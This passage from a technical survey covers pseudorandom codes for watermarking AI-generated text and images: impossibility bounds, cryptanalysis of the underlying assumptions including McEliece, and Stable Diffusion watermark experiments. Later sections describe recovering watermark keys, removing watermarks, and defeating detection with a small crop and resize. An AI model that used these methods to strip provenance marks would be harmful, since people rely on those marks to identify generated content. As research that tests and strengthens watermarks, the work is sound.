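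## What has been proved impossible

For some codes and channels, there is a proven limit on the fraction of errors that can be tolerated. In September 2026, Dehmel and Li proved that no public-key binary code with at least two messages survives every channel that deletes more than 20.74 per cent of the bits, if the channel can read the codeword and use the public key.

### What two random strings have in common

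The limit depends on the longest common subsequence of two random binary strings of length n. This subsequence has at least about n/2 bits, because each string contains about n/2 zeros.

A simple strategy raises this to two thirds. It reads both strings from left to right and keeps the next bit if the strings agree on it. If they disagree, it skips ahead in one string until it finds the bit that comes next in the other, alternating which string it skips in from one disagreement to the next. An agreement uses up two bits. A disagreement uses up four on average, because the search for a matching bit takes two more. Each kept bit therefore uses up three bits on average, and the two strings have 2n bits between them, so the strategy keeps about 2n/3 bits.

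Heineman, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences*, raised the proven lower bound on this share to 79.26 per cent with a computation over all 4.4 trillion pairs of 21-bit strings. The exact value is unknown. Simulations suggest about 81.2 per cent, and the best proven upper bound is 82.63 per cent.

### Two messages, one string

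Dehmel and Li's attack works as follows for two messages A and B:

1. The channel receives a codeword for A.
2. It uses the public key to produce a codeword for B.
3. It computes a longest common subsequence of the two codewords, using a fixed rule to choose if there are several.
4. It deletes every bit of the received codeword that is not part of this subsequence.

A second channel does the same with A and B exchanged. The codeword for A could be 0011 and the codeword for B could be 0101. This example comes from *Expected Length of the Longest Common Subsequence of Multiple Strings* (Li, Ren and Wen, 2025).

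| Message | Codeword | Bit deleted | String that reaches the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0011 | Fourth | 001 |
| B | 0101 | Second | 001 |

The decoder receives 001 in both cases and can return only one message. The channels need a fixed rule because the two codewords also have 011 in common. If one channel produced 001 and the other 011, the decoder might distinguish the messages.

Both channels compute their output from one random codeword for A and one for B, so the string that reaches the decoder has the same distribution whichever message the sender chose. For at least one of the messages, the decoder therefore fails about half the time. This holds even though each message in a real code has a huge number of possible codewords and two separate attacks would almost never produce the same string. With 1,000 bits and 25 per cent deletions, the chance of a match is at most about e⁻¹²⁵.

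The proof also requires the longest common subsequence of two codewords to be as long as that of two random strings. Anyone with the public key can encode two messages and compute the longest common subsequence of the resulting codewords in about n² steps. If it were usually shorter than for random strings, this test would distinguish codewords from random strings, and the code would not be pseudorandom.

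The 20.74 per cent figure is 100 minus 79.26. If the simulations are right, the argument's true limit is about 18.8 per cent. Because of the upper bound of 82.63 per cent, the argument can never rule out deletion rates below 17.37 per cent.

### The price of looking random

Ordinary codes can do much better. A code with only two messages could encode one as all 0s and the other as all 1s, and it would survive the deletion of all but one bit. With three or more messages, at least two codewords must have the same majority bit, so deleting half the bits of each can make them identical.

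Even for codes with many messages, the limit is closer to one half than to 20.74 per cent. Bukh, Guruswami and Håstad showed that binary codes with a positive rate can survive about 41 per cent deletions, according to *Improved Bounds for Codes Correcting Insertions and Deletions* (2021). *The zero-rate threshold for adversarial bit-deletions is less than 1/2* (2021) proves that such codes cannot survive a fraction of deletions arbitrarily close to one half. A public-key pseudorandom code can reach at most about half the tolerance of ordinary codes.

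The loss is smaller with larger alphabets, because random strings then have less in common. Heineman and colleagues' bounds put the ceiling at 31.78 per cent for three symbols and 60.62 per cent for ten. For a large alphabet of q symbols, the share that random strings have in common is close to 2/√q, so the ceiling is about 98 per cent with 10,000 symbols. The theorem requires an alphabet of fixed size, so it does not cover Golowich and Moitra's indexing code.

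### Codes outside the theorem

The collision does not affect a zero-bit code, because both codewords stand for the same message. If a watermark carries user numbers, the provider might be unable to tell which of two users requested a text, but could still detect the watermark.

The proof does not cover secret-key codes either, because the channel could not produce the second codeword by itself. However, the proof uses the public key only to generate fresh codewords, so the same collision would work for an attacker who has no key but can request codewords for the other message.

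The theorem also does not cover oblivious channels, because its deletions depend on the codeword. It is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' codes, which assume an oblivious channel and a vanishing share of edits. It is also compatible with the code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues, which is secret-key and, in its basic form, zero-bit.

A channel that can delete half the bits can cause decoding errors without using the public key. In Dehmel and Li's example, the channel finds the codeword's majority bit and keeps only n/2 copies of it. Codewords for two different messages have the same majority bit at least half the time, and the channel then outputs the same string for both. The decoder therefore succeeds at most about three quarters of the time for at least one of the two messages.

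Dehmel and Li's proofs do not use soundness. If soundness is required, the majority channel also defeats zero-bit and secret-key codes, because its output is always one of two fixed strings, n/2 zeros or n/2 ones, and a sound decoder must reject both. This is consistent with Christ and Gunn's theorem that a zero-bit code can survive random deletion of 90 per cent of its bits, because random deletions do not depend on which bit is in the minority.

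### Decoders that return several messages

Dehmel and Li extend the attack to decoders that might otherwise avoid the collision by returning a short list of possible messages. If the list can contain up to L messages, the channel generates codewords for L other messages and deletes symbols from the transmitted codeword until only a subsequence common to all L + 1 codewords remains. The list must omit at least one of the L + 1 messages, so for some message the decoder fails with probability at least about 1/(L + 1).

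More strings have less in common, so the channel needs more deletions. Combining the theorem with Heineman and colleagues' bounds gives these ceilings for binary codes:

| Messages on the list | Proven common share | Deletion rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.26% | Above 20.74% |
| 2 | 71.15% | Above 28.85% |
| 4 | 63.92% | Above 36.08% |
| 9 | 58.23% | Above 41.77% |
| 14 | 55.84% | Above 44.16% |

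Li and colleagues proved that the common share of d random strings is one half plus an amount proportional to 1/√d. Their strategy keeps whichever bit comes next in most of the strings and skips ahead to that bit in the others. With many strings, the majority is only slightly larger than half, so each string uses almost two bits on average for every bit kept. The ceilings therefore approach one half as the list grows.

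The attack also needs more computation as the lists grow. For codewords of n bits and lists of L messages, it takes about n^(L+1) steps, which is polynomial for any fixed L. But with codewords of 10,000 bits and lists of nine messages, that is about 10⁴⁰ steps. In that case the theorem still rules out a proof of robustness against all efficient channels, but no one could carry out the attack.

### A ceiling for every sound code

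*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how many substitutions a code can survive, which covers zero-bit and secret-key codes. The proof uses a channel that replaces every symbol with a random symbol from the alphabet, without looking at the original. The output is a uniformly random string, independent of the codeword and the key. No code can be both sound and robust to this channel, because soundness requires the decoder to reject the string and robustness requires it to accept.

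For an alphabet of q symbols, a random replacement equals the original symbol with probability 1/q. The channel therefore changes about a fraction

1 − 1/q

of the symbols, and no sound code can survive every channel that changes slightly more than this. The limit is one half for bits and three quarters for an alphabet of four symbols.

The formal model is a *zero-bit tamper-detection code*, whose decoder labels a string as valid, tampered or invalid. The theorem of Francati and colleagues does not assume pseudorandom codewords or limited computing power, so no hardness assumption could get around it. Allowing more false alarms helps little. If the decoder may flag any given unrelated string with probability 1 per cent, it still misses at least about 99 per cent of codewords after the random replacement.

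The limit is tight, because a code described by Francati and colleagues survives any fraction of random substitutions below 1 − 1/q. Its only codeword is the secret key itself, and it accepts any string close enough to the key, much like the scheme with one secret string of coin flips. For bits, Christ and Gunn's code reaches the same limit with codewords that look random.

The formula constrains text watermarks only weakly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it rules out only watermarks that would survive replacing more than 99.999 per cent of the tokens. Mazor and colleagues' example with "zero" and "one" gives a much lower limit, half of the tokens, because it accounts for the text's low entropy.

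### From substitutions to edits

Edits include substitutions, so if no code can survive some rate of substitutions, no code can survive the same rate of edits. If a substitution counts as a deletion plus an insertion, the corresponding rate of edits is twice the rate of substitutions.

An editor can defeat any sound binary code whose codewords look random, including zero-bit and secret-key codes, with insertions and deletions totalling about 41.47 per cent of the codeword length n. The editor draws an unrelated random string of length n and computes its longest common subsequence with the codeword. Deleting the codeword's remaining bits, about 20.74 per cent of n, and inserting the random string's remaining bits, also about 20.74 per cent, turns the codeword into the random string, which a sound decoder must reject. This attack needs no key. Replacing every bit at random takes edits totalling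 about 100 per cent of n under the same count.

These ceilings all apply to a limited number of changes. A general impossibility proof, summarised by Francati and colleagues, shows that no watermark can resist an editor who can rewrite without limit while preserving quality.

### Why generic cryptography is not enough

Two papers from 2025 prove limits on the assumptions from which a pseudorandom code can be built. Cryptographers often use *black-box* constructions, which build new tools from generic ones, such as one-way functions or public-key encryption, without relying on how those work inside. Garg and colleagues proved that almost no generic tool can be used in a black-box construction of a binary pseudorandom code that survives a constant rate of random bit flips.

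The simple code made of many keyed-function blocks illustrates the difficulty, because its decoder works only if at least one block is undamaged. A 256-bit block has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving intact if 1 per cent of the bits are wrong, but only about a two-in-a-trillion chance if 10 per cent are. Shorter blocks would survive more often, but they would also repeat, which would reveal the code.

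Garg and colleagues show that no cleverer design avoids this problem. They model the generic tool as a *random oracle*, a function that returns an independent random output for each input, and let only the encoder and decoder use it. They then remove the oracle in stages:

1. There may be some inputs that the decoder often uses, even on random strings. There can be only polynomially many of these, so their outputs can go into the secret key.
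2. The decoder replaces the outputs for all other inputs with fresh coin flips. This causes an error only if the encoder has used the same input.
3. If each of these inputs is rare enough, the noise makes such a coincidence unlikely.
4. The resulting code works without the oracle, so its codewords would have to look random even to an observer with unlimited computing power. That is impossible, because such an observer can try every key.

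The third step is the main technical result. Let η be the rate of bit flips, and let ρ = 1 − 2η. If the decoder uses each remaining input with probability at most α on a random string, then for each pair of evaluations the chance that encoder and decoder use the same one is at most

α^(½ · (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)).

At η = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.11, so the bound for α = 2⁻¹²⁸ is about one in 17,000. As η approaches zero, the exponent does too, and the bound becomes useless. The proof uses *hypercontractivity*, a theorem about how noise spreads any small set of bit strings over many others.

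The result extends from random oracles to *crypto oracles*, which are efficient programs with access to a secret random function. Lin, Mook and Wichs showed that crypto oracles can implement powerful tools, including an ideal form of program obfuscation. The separation therefore covers public-key encryption as well as one-way functions.

In *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025) reached a similar conclusion for *local* oracles, where a limited number of answers can affect only a limited number of other answers. Random oracles are local, and so are trapdoor permutations, a classical basis for public-key encryption.

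According to *Paper Summary*, an online account by one of the paper's authors, a pseudorandom code is different because once the encoder has produced a codeword, the decoder must give the same answer for every string near it. For a codeword of 1,000 bits and up to 10 per cent errors, that is more than 10¹³⁹ strings. A local oracle has no such clusters of related inputs, so the code must get them from another source. LPN is a natural source because the problem already includes noise.

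Both separations concern binary codes and constant error rates, so they do not affect the codes built from one-way functions for error rates that shrink towards zero. Ghentiyala and Guruswami observed that if the alphabet can grow, even slowly, treating groups of bits as single symbols makes it easy to build codes for constant error rates from one-way functions. For very large alphabets, Döttling and colleagues encrypt the message, apply a Reed–Solomon code and scramble each symbol with a keyed permutation.

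The separations also apply to codes that survive edits. A binary code that survives edits to 5 per cent of its bits also survives random flips at a rate of 4 per cent, because the flips are very unlikely to exceed the 5 per cent limit. In a codeword of 100,000 bits, the number of flips would have to be 16 standard deviations above average to do so. The code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues therefore needed an assumption such as the permuted codes conjecture. Secret-key codes that survive n^(1−c) edits are not affected, because the fraction of edits they tolerate shrinks as the codeword length n grows.

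### Limits on codes and limits on proofs

The black-box separations do not prove that any code is impossible. They leave open constructions based on specific assumptions such as LPN, and constructions that use the internal workings of a one-way function. The upper limits on substitutions, deletions and edits do apply to the codes themselves, and the table compares these limits with what is proven for known binary codes.

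| Codes covered | What the channel can read | Impossible to survive | Proven to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound codes | Nothing | More than 50% random substitutions | Any constant rate below 50% |
| All sound codes | The codeword | 50% deletions | About one edit per 11,000 bits |
| Sound codes that look random | The codeword | More than 41.47% insertions and deletions | About one edit per 11,000 bits |
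| Public-key codes with at least two messages | The codeword and the public key | More than 20.74% deletions | No constant rate |

Only the first row is settled. For arbitrary insertions and deletions, the edit rate proved impossible to tolerate is more than 4,000 times the rate that a code has been proved to tolerate. Part of this gap comes from loose estimates in the proofs, since the code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues tolerated edits to well over 1 per cent of its bits in the worked example with exact matches.

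Huang and colleagues' limit of n^(1−c) edits likewise comes from their method, which uses the CGK embedding. No theorem shows that every public-key code must have this limit, and a zero-bit public-key code could survive a constant fraction of edits without contradicting any of these results. For codes with several messages, Dehmel and Li leave open the range between 20.74 and 50 per cent deletions when the deletions can depend on the codeword but not on the public key.

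## Attacks on the hardness assumptions

Every proof that codewords look random to all efficient algorithms needs an unproven assumption, such as the hardness of LPN. A proof without one would also prove that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, an efficient algorithm could search for a key that fits the codewords it had seen. The evidence for an assumption therefore comes from attempts to break it. A successful attack refutes the assumption or shows which parameters are too small, and repeated failures give some reason for confidence. Researchers have long tried to break LPN, whereas the permuted codes conjecture dates only from December 2025.

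### Searching for a hidden check

In Christ and Gunn's code, the bits at the positions of a secret check have the same parity in every codeword, apart from noise. An attacker can pick t positions, XOR the bits there in each of many codewords, and count how often the result is 1. This frequency differs noticeably from one half if the positions form a secret check, but for almost no other choice of positions.

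With checks on ten positions and 10 per cent noise, an attacker needs only about 20,000 codewords to tell a real check from all the false candidates in a code of 5,600 bits. The obstacle is the number of candidates, about 8 × 10³⁰. This number grows quasipolynomially with the code length n, like n^O(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. When n rises from about 1,000 to about a million, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ rises from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

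Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove that a similar search breaks any code that hides one noise-tolerant bit. Each codeword contains a random string x, a bit f(x) computed from x by a secret rule f, and any further bits, all in a fixed secret order. Suppose that, with probability ρ, noise replaces each bit of x with a fresh random bit. The bit f(x) is noise-tolerant if it stays the same with probability at least 1/2 + 1/q, where q is some polynomial in n.

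The proof writes bits as +1 and −1 and uses Fourier analysis, which expresses any such rule as a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x).

Here S runs over all sets of positions, and χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x in S. The weight f̂(S) measures how well that parity predicts f(x), and the squares of all the weights add up to 1. One randomised bit is enough to randomise a whole product, so noise reduces the contribution of a set S by a factor of (1 − ρ)^|S|. Noise tolerance then means that

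Σ (1 − ρ)^|S| · f̂(S)² ≥ 2/q.

Sets with more than t positions contribute at most (1 − ρ)^t in total. If t satisfies (1 − ρ)^t = 1/q, the smaller sets must contribute at least 1/q in total. For constant ρ, this t is proportional to log n. There are only n^O(log n) sets that small, so at least one of them has a weight that an attacker can measure in n^O(log n) steps. For example, if 10 per cent of the bits are wrong (ρ = 0.2) and f keeps its value 50.1 per cent of the time, some parity on at most 31 positions helps predict the hidden bit.

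The theorem covers Christ and Gunn's code and the code that Golowich and Moitra build from local weak pseudorandom functions. Ghentiyala and Guruswami's hyperloop is also small enough to find by brute force. The argument does not apply to permuted Reed–Solomon codes, because no single bit of a codeword is a noise-tolerant function of the others, and their decoder needs many symbols at once.

### Recovering keys at practical sizes

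Real watermarks use checks on far fewer positions than the theory assumes. In most of their experiments, Gunn and colleagues use checks on three positions in a codeword of 16,384 bits, one bit for each number in the starting noise. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that an attacker can recover the key in about n³ steps, where n is the codeword length, by testing every possible check against watermarked images.

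One computer can test all of the roughly 7 × 10¹¹ sets of three positions within hours. If 7.4 per cent of the recovered bits are wrong, about 300 images are enough to identify the real checks. With two positions per check, the watermark survives more damage to the image, but Gunn and colleagues rejected that option because there are only 134 million pairs to test. They also advise against using their scheme where undetectability is critical. An image classifier they had trained did no better than guessing on new images, but a general-purpose classifier is a weak test because it does not search for parity checks.

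An attacker who has the public key can search for checks faster. A check on t positions means that t rows of the public matrix G XOR to zero. The attack in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the matrix into two halves, lists XORs of about t/2 rows from each half, and looks for entries that appear in both lists. For t = 4 and n = 16,384, each complete list has about 34 million entries, while the full matrix has about 3 × 10¹⁵ sets of four rows. The attacker doesn't need every check, so shorter lists are often enough.

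Gunn and colleagues suggest checks on seven positions for cryptographic undetectability. A codeword of this length has about 2⁸⁶ such checks, but Wang and colleagues estimate that their attack takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations for every check size from three to seven.

They also found a flaw in how the software generates keys. To save time, it draws a small number of random rows and computes each remaining row of G as the XOR of t − 1 earlier ones. If two rows use the same combination, they are identical, and the codeword has equal bits at those two positions, apart from noise. This acts as a check on only two positions. In the text scheme with 131,072 bits and t = 4, about 130,000 rows are each computed from one of 375 million possible combinations, so about 22 pairs coincide. Drawing the checks first and computing G from them avoids the problem but slows key generation.

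On Stable Diffusion with t = 3, the search recovered at least one check from every key and then detected 93 per cent of watermarked samples without false alarms. With t = 4, it succeeded for 79 per cent of keys and detected 66 per cent of samples. The attacks also worked on text from a DeepSeek model, although the text had to be unusually random to carry the watermark. Another attack uses the public key to estimate the encoder's noise and then removes the watermark with fewer changes than random damage would need.

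Larger checks stop these searches only if the codewords are also long. According to Wang and colleagues, their search would take 2¹²⁸ operations if codewords had about a million bits with 15 positions per check, or about eight million bits with 13. Noise increases the required length further. If 20 per cent of the bits are wrong, a code with 15 positions per check needs codewords of about 290 million bits for a margin of four standard deviations.

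A provider can block the attacks that start from the public key by keeping G secret, but this does not stop the n³ search, which uses only watermarked images.

### New support for LPN

LPN concerns a random matrix with no planted checks, so the searches for such checks do not solve it. Researchers have long wanted to show that random LPN instances are as hard as the hardest instances of some related problem. Earlier results of this kind applied only when the noise was extremely close to 50 per cent, which is too much for public-key encryption.

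In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) base the hardness of LPN on a worst-case assumption for noise rates as low as n^(−α), for any constant α below 1. They show how to turn any efficient LPN solver into two efficient algorithms. For every matrix, either the first corrects random errors in the code the matrix generates, or the second distinguishes noisy codewords of the dual code from random strings. LPN is therefore hard if no such pair of algorithms exists.

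This also supports LPN at the constant noise rates pseudorandom codes use, because anyone can add noise to a low-noise instance. But the result concerns polynomial-time solvers. It does not establish the subexponential version of LPN Christ and Gunn use in one proof, or the planted XOR assumption they use in the other.

### Leaving out one scrambling step

The permuted codes conjecture concerns codewords hidden by a secret permutation of the positions, a secret permutation of the symbols at each position, and random noise. Christ, Golowich and colleagues show that any two of these steps are not enough in general to hide a codeword.

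| Step left out | Codes that fail | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reed–Solomon codes | Published in 2021 against an earlier "toy conjecture" |
| Permutation of positions | Binary linear codes with an efficient decoder | XOR two codewords, then run the decoder |
| Permutations of symbols | Reed–Solomon codes | Measure the rank of a matrix of products |

The toy conjecture dates from 2017. After the attack, cryptographers repaired it by revealing only some of each codeword's symbols.

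If the positions of a binary code are not permuted, only noise and a fixed mask protect it. The mask cancels when an attacker XORs two codewords, which leaves another codeword with roughly twice as much noise. For example, if 5 per cent of the bits in each codeword were wrong, 9.5 per cent are wrong in the result. If the ordinary decoder can still correct these errors, the attacker can distinguish the codewords from random strings, on which the decoder would almost never succeed.

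The attack for the third case is new. Take the polynomials 2x + 3 and x + 1 modulo 7, with their values at the points 1 to 6:

5 0 2 4 6 1
2 3 4 5 6 0

In every column, the upper symbol is twice the lower one plus 1, modulo 7. Shuffling the columns preserves this relation. For random symbols, the chance that some rule of this form fits all six columns is at most one in 2,401.

For polynomials of higher degree, the relations involve products of symbols. Suppose the polynomials have degree at most k. The attack then works as follows:

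1. The attacker writes T codewords below one another. Each undamaged column contains the values p₁(a), …, p_T(a) of T unknown polynomials at the same unknown point a.
2. For each column, the attacker computes all products of up to r symbols, with repeats allowed. This gives a new matrix with one row for each kind of product.
3. Every entry in an undamaged column is the value at a of a polynomial of degree at most kr. Such polynomials form a space of dimension kr + 1, so the undamaged columns have rank at most kr + 1, however many rows there are.
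4. Each damaged column raises the rank by at most 1. If the rank is well below the number of rows, the strings are codewords.

With the earlier example of n = 100,000 and k = 10, three codewords and any 1,000 positions are enough for the attack. Products of up to 12 symbols give 455 rows. If the encoder randomises one symbol in 32, about 91 of the 1,000 columns are damaged, so the rank is at most about 121 + 91 = 212. For random symbols, the rank would almost certainly be 455. A laptop can compute the rank and tell the two cases apart almost instantly.

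Applying a separate symbol permutation at each position stops this attack. In the small example, the permutations might turn the first column into 3 and 6 and the second into 1 and 1, so no single polynomial rule would fit all the columns.

### Evidence for the permuted codes conjecture

Christ, Golowich and colleagues support the conjecture in two ways. First, they prove that it follows from the *permuted puzzles* conjecture, the repaired version of the toy conjecture. In a permuted puzzle, a single secret permutation gives every position-symbol pair its own label. Each sample consists of the labels for a random selection of positions in a fresh codeword.

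The proof converts puzzles into permuted codewords. Labels for different positions eventually appear in the same sample, but two labels for the same position never do, because a codeword has only one symbol there. With three positions and two symbols, for example, there are six labels, A to F. If A eventually appears with B, C, D and E but never with F, then A and F belong to the same position. After grouping all the labels this way, the attacker can arrange the positions and rename the symbols at random, then fill the gaps with random symbols to get a permuted codeword with noise.

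Anyone who could break permuted codes could also break permuted puzzles, so the newer permuted codes conjecture is at least as safe as the older permuted puzzles conjecture. But Christ, Golowich and colleagues describe both as relatively new.

The other support is a theorem that needs no hardness assumption. For an alphabet of constant size and a code whose dual distance grows like a power of n, about log n permuted codewords are almost perfectly uniform, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not tell them from random strings.

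Because the positions are in random order, an observer of T codewords can use only the number of times each possible column of T symbols occurs. With q symbols there are q^T possible columns. Any fewer than d positions of a random codeword are exactly uniform, so tests on few positions reveal nothing. Tests on many positions fail because of the noise. The resulting bound on the observer's advantage is

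nT · C(n + q^T − 1, q^T − 1) · (1 − η)^(d/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and η is the probability that noise replaces a symbol with a random one.

For a binary code with a million bits, d = 2,000 and η = 0.2, the bound is below one in a trillion for four codewords. For five codewords, it is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative, because the number of possible columns doubles from 16 to 32.

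The theorem does not cover the code for edits, whose alphabet has about as many symbols as the codeword has positions. With an alphabet of q = 100,000 symbols, even two codewords have ten billion possible columns, so the bound is useless. This gap matters little for a few codewords, because the symbol permutations hide everything except the positions where two codewords agree, and each pair agrees at about one position. But a real attacker would collect many codewords, and the theorem does not cover large collections for any alphabet.

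### The attacks on McEliece in 2026

Among older schemes, the McEliece cryptosystem is the most similar to public-key pseudorandom codes. Its public key is a scrambled generator matrix for a code that only the key holder can decode. The sender encodes a message with this matrix and adds errors. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that their rank attack can also break McEliece encryption with Reed–Solomon codes from encrypted messages alone.

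The standard version, Classic McEliece, uses binary Goppa codes, which are closely related to Reed–Solomon codes. It had resisted attack for nearly 50 years, and the standards body ISO adopted it in June 2026, according to the news page *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). But methods for distinguishing its public keys from random matrices had been improving. Hemmert and Wiemers (2025) published one that they estimated to be faster than earlier methods, though still impractical for real keys. In June 2026, Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) presented a heuristic subexponential attack on the McEliece cryptosystem.

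*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) gave a distinguisher that provably runs in n^O(log n) steps. It sets aside one column of the matrix and uses the others to find polynomials that must equal zero at that column if the code comes from a Reed–Solomon code. In the example modulo 7, it would derive the rule from five columns and test it on the sixth. The idea came from a failed attempt to build a kind of private database search that others had proposed building from permuted puzzles.

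This distinguisher can be used to decrypt messages as well as to recognise a key, as the cryptographer Chris Peikert explained in the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026). The attacker attaches the encrypted message to the public key as an extra row and runs the distinguisher for each position. The message has an error at that position if the enlarged matrix looks random, and no error if it still looks structured. Ghoshal and colleagues rely on unproven heuristics for this step. Peikert added that attackers had broken virtually all variants of McEliece that use other codes, and that he had never heard a good explanation of why the original survived.

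Two weeks later, *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) proposed a way to recover the secret key. *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) objected that the first version assumed its equations were independent, while experiments showed they were not. Vedenev revised the attack and says the objections no longer apply. The attack has solved three public McEliece challenges, two of them previously unsolved.

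Vedenev estimates that attacking Classic McEliece would take 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ bit operations, not counting memory access, if the heuristics hold. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the lower figure would take about 39 years. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) also gives estimates that depend on unproven conditions. Ivezic (2026), in *Classic McEliece*, reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security now advises against new deployments, although no practical attack exists.

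These attacks rely on Reed–Solomon structure in a linear code, so they do not apply directly to the codes from earlier sections. Christ and Gunn's public matrix has no such structure, and scrambled codewords over a large alphabet no longer form a linear code. The attacks matter more for public-key codes whose public key is a disguised matrix from an algebraic code.

### Public-key codes with distorted or noisy matrices

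Dyseryn and colleagues designed their public-key code to resist the quasipolynomial-time search for small parity checks. They conjecture that even subexponential-time algorithms cannot recognise its codewords. The conjecture depends on a new family of *distorted McEliece* assumptions, which state that multiplying the public key by a sparse matrix with a constant number of 1s in each row hides the Reed–Solomon structure. They support these assumptions with heuristic arguments. A July 2026 revision added a version of the code that carries messages.

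Döttling, Joux and colleagues (2026), in *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model*, disguise the generator matrix differently, by scrambling it and adding sparse random errors to obscure the algebraic structure that known attacks exploit. They call the resulting assumptions *Noisy McEliece* and also conjecture subexponential security. Their code survives substitutions chosen by an adaptive attacker.

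The arguments for both proposals predate the August distinguisher and so do not account for it. Noise alone does not always prevent algebraic attacks, since the rank attack on Reed–Solomon codes still works when several per cent of the symbols are wrong.

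## Experiments with generated text and images

The theorems about edits apply to very long codewords, but a practical watermark has to fit into a single image, video clip or text answer. Researchers have tested pseudorandom codes at these practical lengths, mostly on images and video. The tests below use Christ and Gunn's sparse-check code or close variants of it. The proofs for that code in watermarks of this kind cover only substitutions.

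### A codeword in the starting noise

Gunn and colleagues tested their image watermark on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available latent diffusion model. The model represents a picture of 512 × 512 pixels as a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, so it starts from 16,384 random numbers. The watermark works as follows:

1. The encoder produces a codeword of 16,384 bits.
2. The software draws 16,384 normally distributed numbers, keeps their sizes and takes their signs from the codeword.
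3. The model turns these numbers into a picture in the usual way.
4. The detector converts the picture back into a grid and runs the denoising in reverse, without knowing the prompt.
5. It removes the secret mask from the recovered signs and tests the secret parity checks.

A number drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. Choosing the signs at random therefore doesn't change the distribution of the starting noise, and signs taken from a codeword look random to anyone without the key.

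The recovered numbers are approximate, so one close to zero may easily have the wrong sign. The detector therefore gives each sign a confidence between 0 and 1. With the default settings, a recovered value of 2 has a confidence of 0.70, while 0.1 has only 0.04. The detector multiplies the confidences within each check, so a check with even one doubtful sign has little weight.

The pseudorandom code watermark had no measurable effect on picture quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of quality, compares a set of pictures with a reference set, and lower scores are better. On prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, pictures scored 63.5 without a watermark and 63.7 with the pseudorandom code, a difference within the measurement error. Two older watermarks in the starting noise did worse. Tree-Ring, which adds a pattern of rings to the noise, scored 68.7, and Gaussian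 Shading, which gives the noise the same signs for every picture, scored 69.9. Gaussian Shading also made pictures from the same prompt look more alike. In one example, a rose always appeared in the same place.

With the false alarm rate set to at most 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in every unedited watermarked picture. Gunn and colleagues then tried ten kinds of alteration, including changes in brightness and contrast, blur, noise, JPEG compression and regeneration by another model. Any alteration strong enough to reduce detection below 99 per cent also raised the FID to at least 70. JPEG compression at quality 20, for example, reduced detection to 94 per cent but visibly blurred the pictures. The software could also recover a 512-bit message, though somewhat less robustly than it detected the watermark. In unedited pictures, it could recover up to about 2,500 bits.

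All ten alterations leave the contents of the picture where they were. The list includes no cropping, rotation or change of scale.

### Why a small crop does so much damage

Because the starting noise has a fixed length, Alrabiah and colleagues treat all changes to an image as substitutions, which is formally correct. But cropping an image and then resizing it shifts its contents across the grid, so the detector compares most cells with the wrong part of the codeword.

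Francati and colleagues measured this effect with the same watermark and model. They removed 15 pixels from each side of a picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, which made almost no visible difference. In more than 1,000 test cases, close to half of the recovered signs were wrong, and the decoder failed every time. In the case they analysed in detail, 48.07 per cent of the signs had flipped.

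The table compares this with their other tests. The last two columns estimate how many standard deviations the number of satisfied checks would be above the number for an unrelated picture. These estimates assume about 15,800 checks, which follows from the published settings, and independent errors of equal weight.

| Change to the picture | Signs flipped | Excess with 3 positions per check | Excess with 7 positions per check |
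|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 10% | 58 | 23 |
| Shrunk to 312 × 312 and enlarged again | 12.1% | 49 | 16 |
| Border replaced with black | 16.7% | 33 | 6.5 |
| Noise, blur and colour adjustments | At most 26% | 12 | 0.7 |
| JPEG compression at quality 15 | 32% | 5 | 0.09 |
| Cropped and resized | 48% | 0.007 | Practically 0 |

With three positions per check, the watermark should survive everything in the table except the crop, and Francati and colleagues found that it did. But the estimates are averages, and some pictures must suffer more errors than others, since Gunn and colleagues failed to detect the watermark in 6 per cent of pictures at the milder JPEG quality of 20.

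The last column shows how detection weakens with larger checks, which are harder to find. Gunn and colleagues report that the detector still works with seven positions per check on unedited pictures, but by this estimate it would fail under heavy noise or compression.

A comparison by Francati and colleagues suggests that the crop has its effect because it moves the picture's contents, although they attribute the effect to the recalculation of every pixel on a new grid. Shrinking and enlarging a picture also recalculates every pixel, but flipped only 12.1 per cent of the signs. Shrinking the picture and leaving it small inside a black border, which moves its contents, flipped about half.

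A rough calculation supports this explanation. Each cell of the grid covers 8 × 8 pixels. The crop and resize moved points near the edge by up to 15 pixels, or almost two cells, but left the centre in place. Only the middle sixteenth of the picture stayed within half a cell of its old position. If 10 per cent of the signs are wrong there and half are wrong everywhere else, the total is 47.5 per cent, close to the measured 48.07 per cent.

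The crop therefore acts much like a deletion in text. It leaves most of the information intact but moves it away from the positions the detector checks. In principle, a detector could try many scales and offsets, as a text detector can try many starting points, but these tests did not include such a search.

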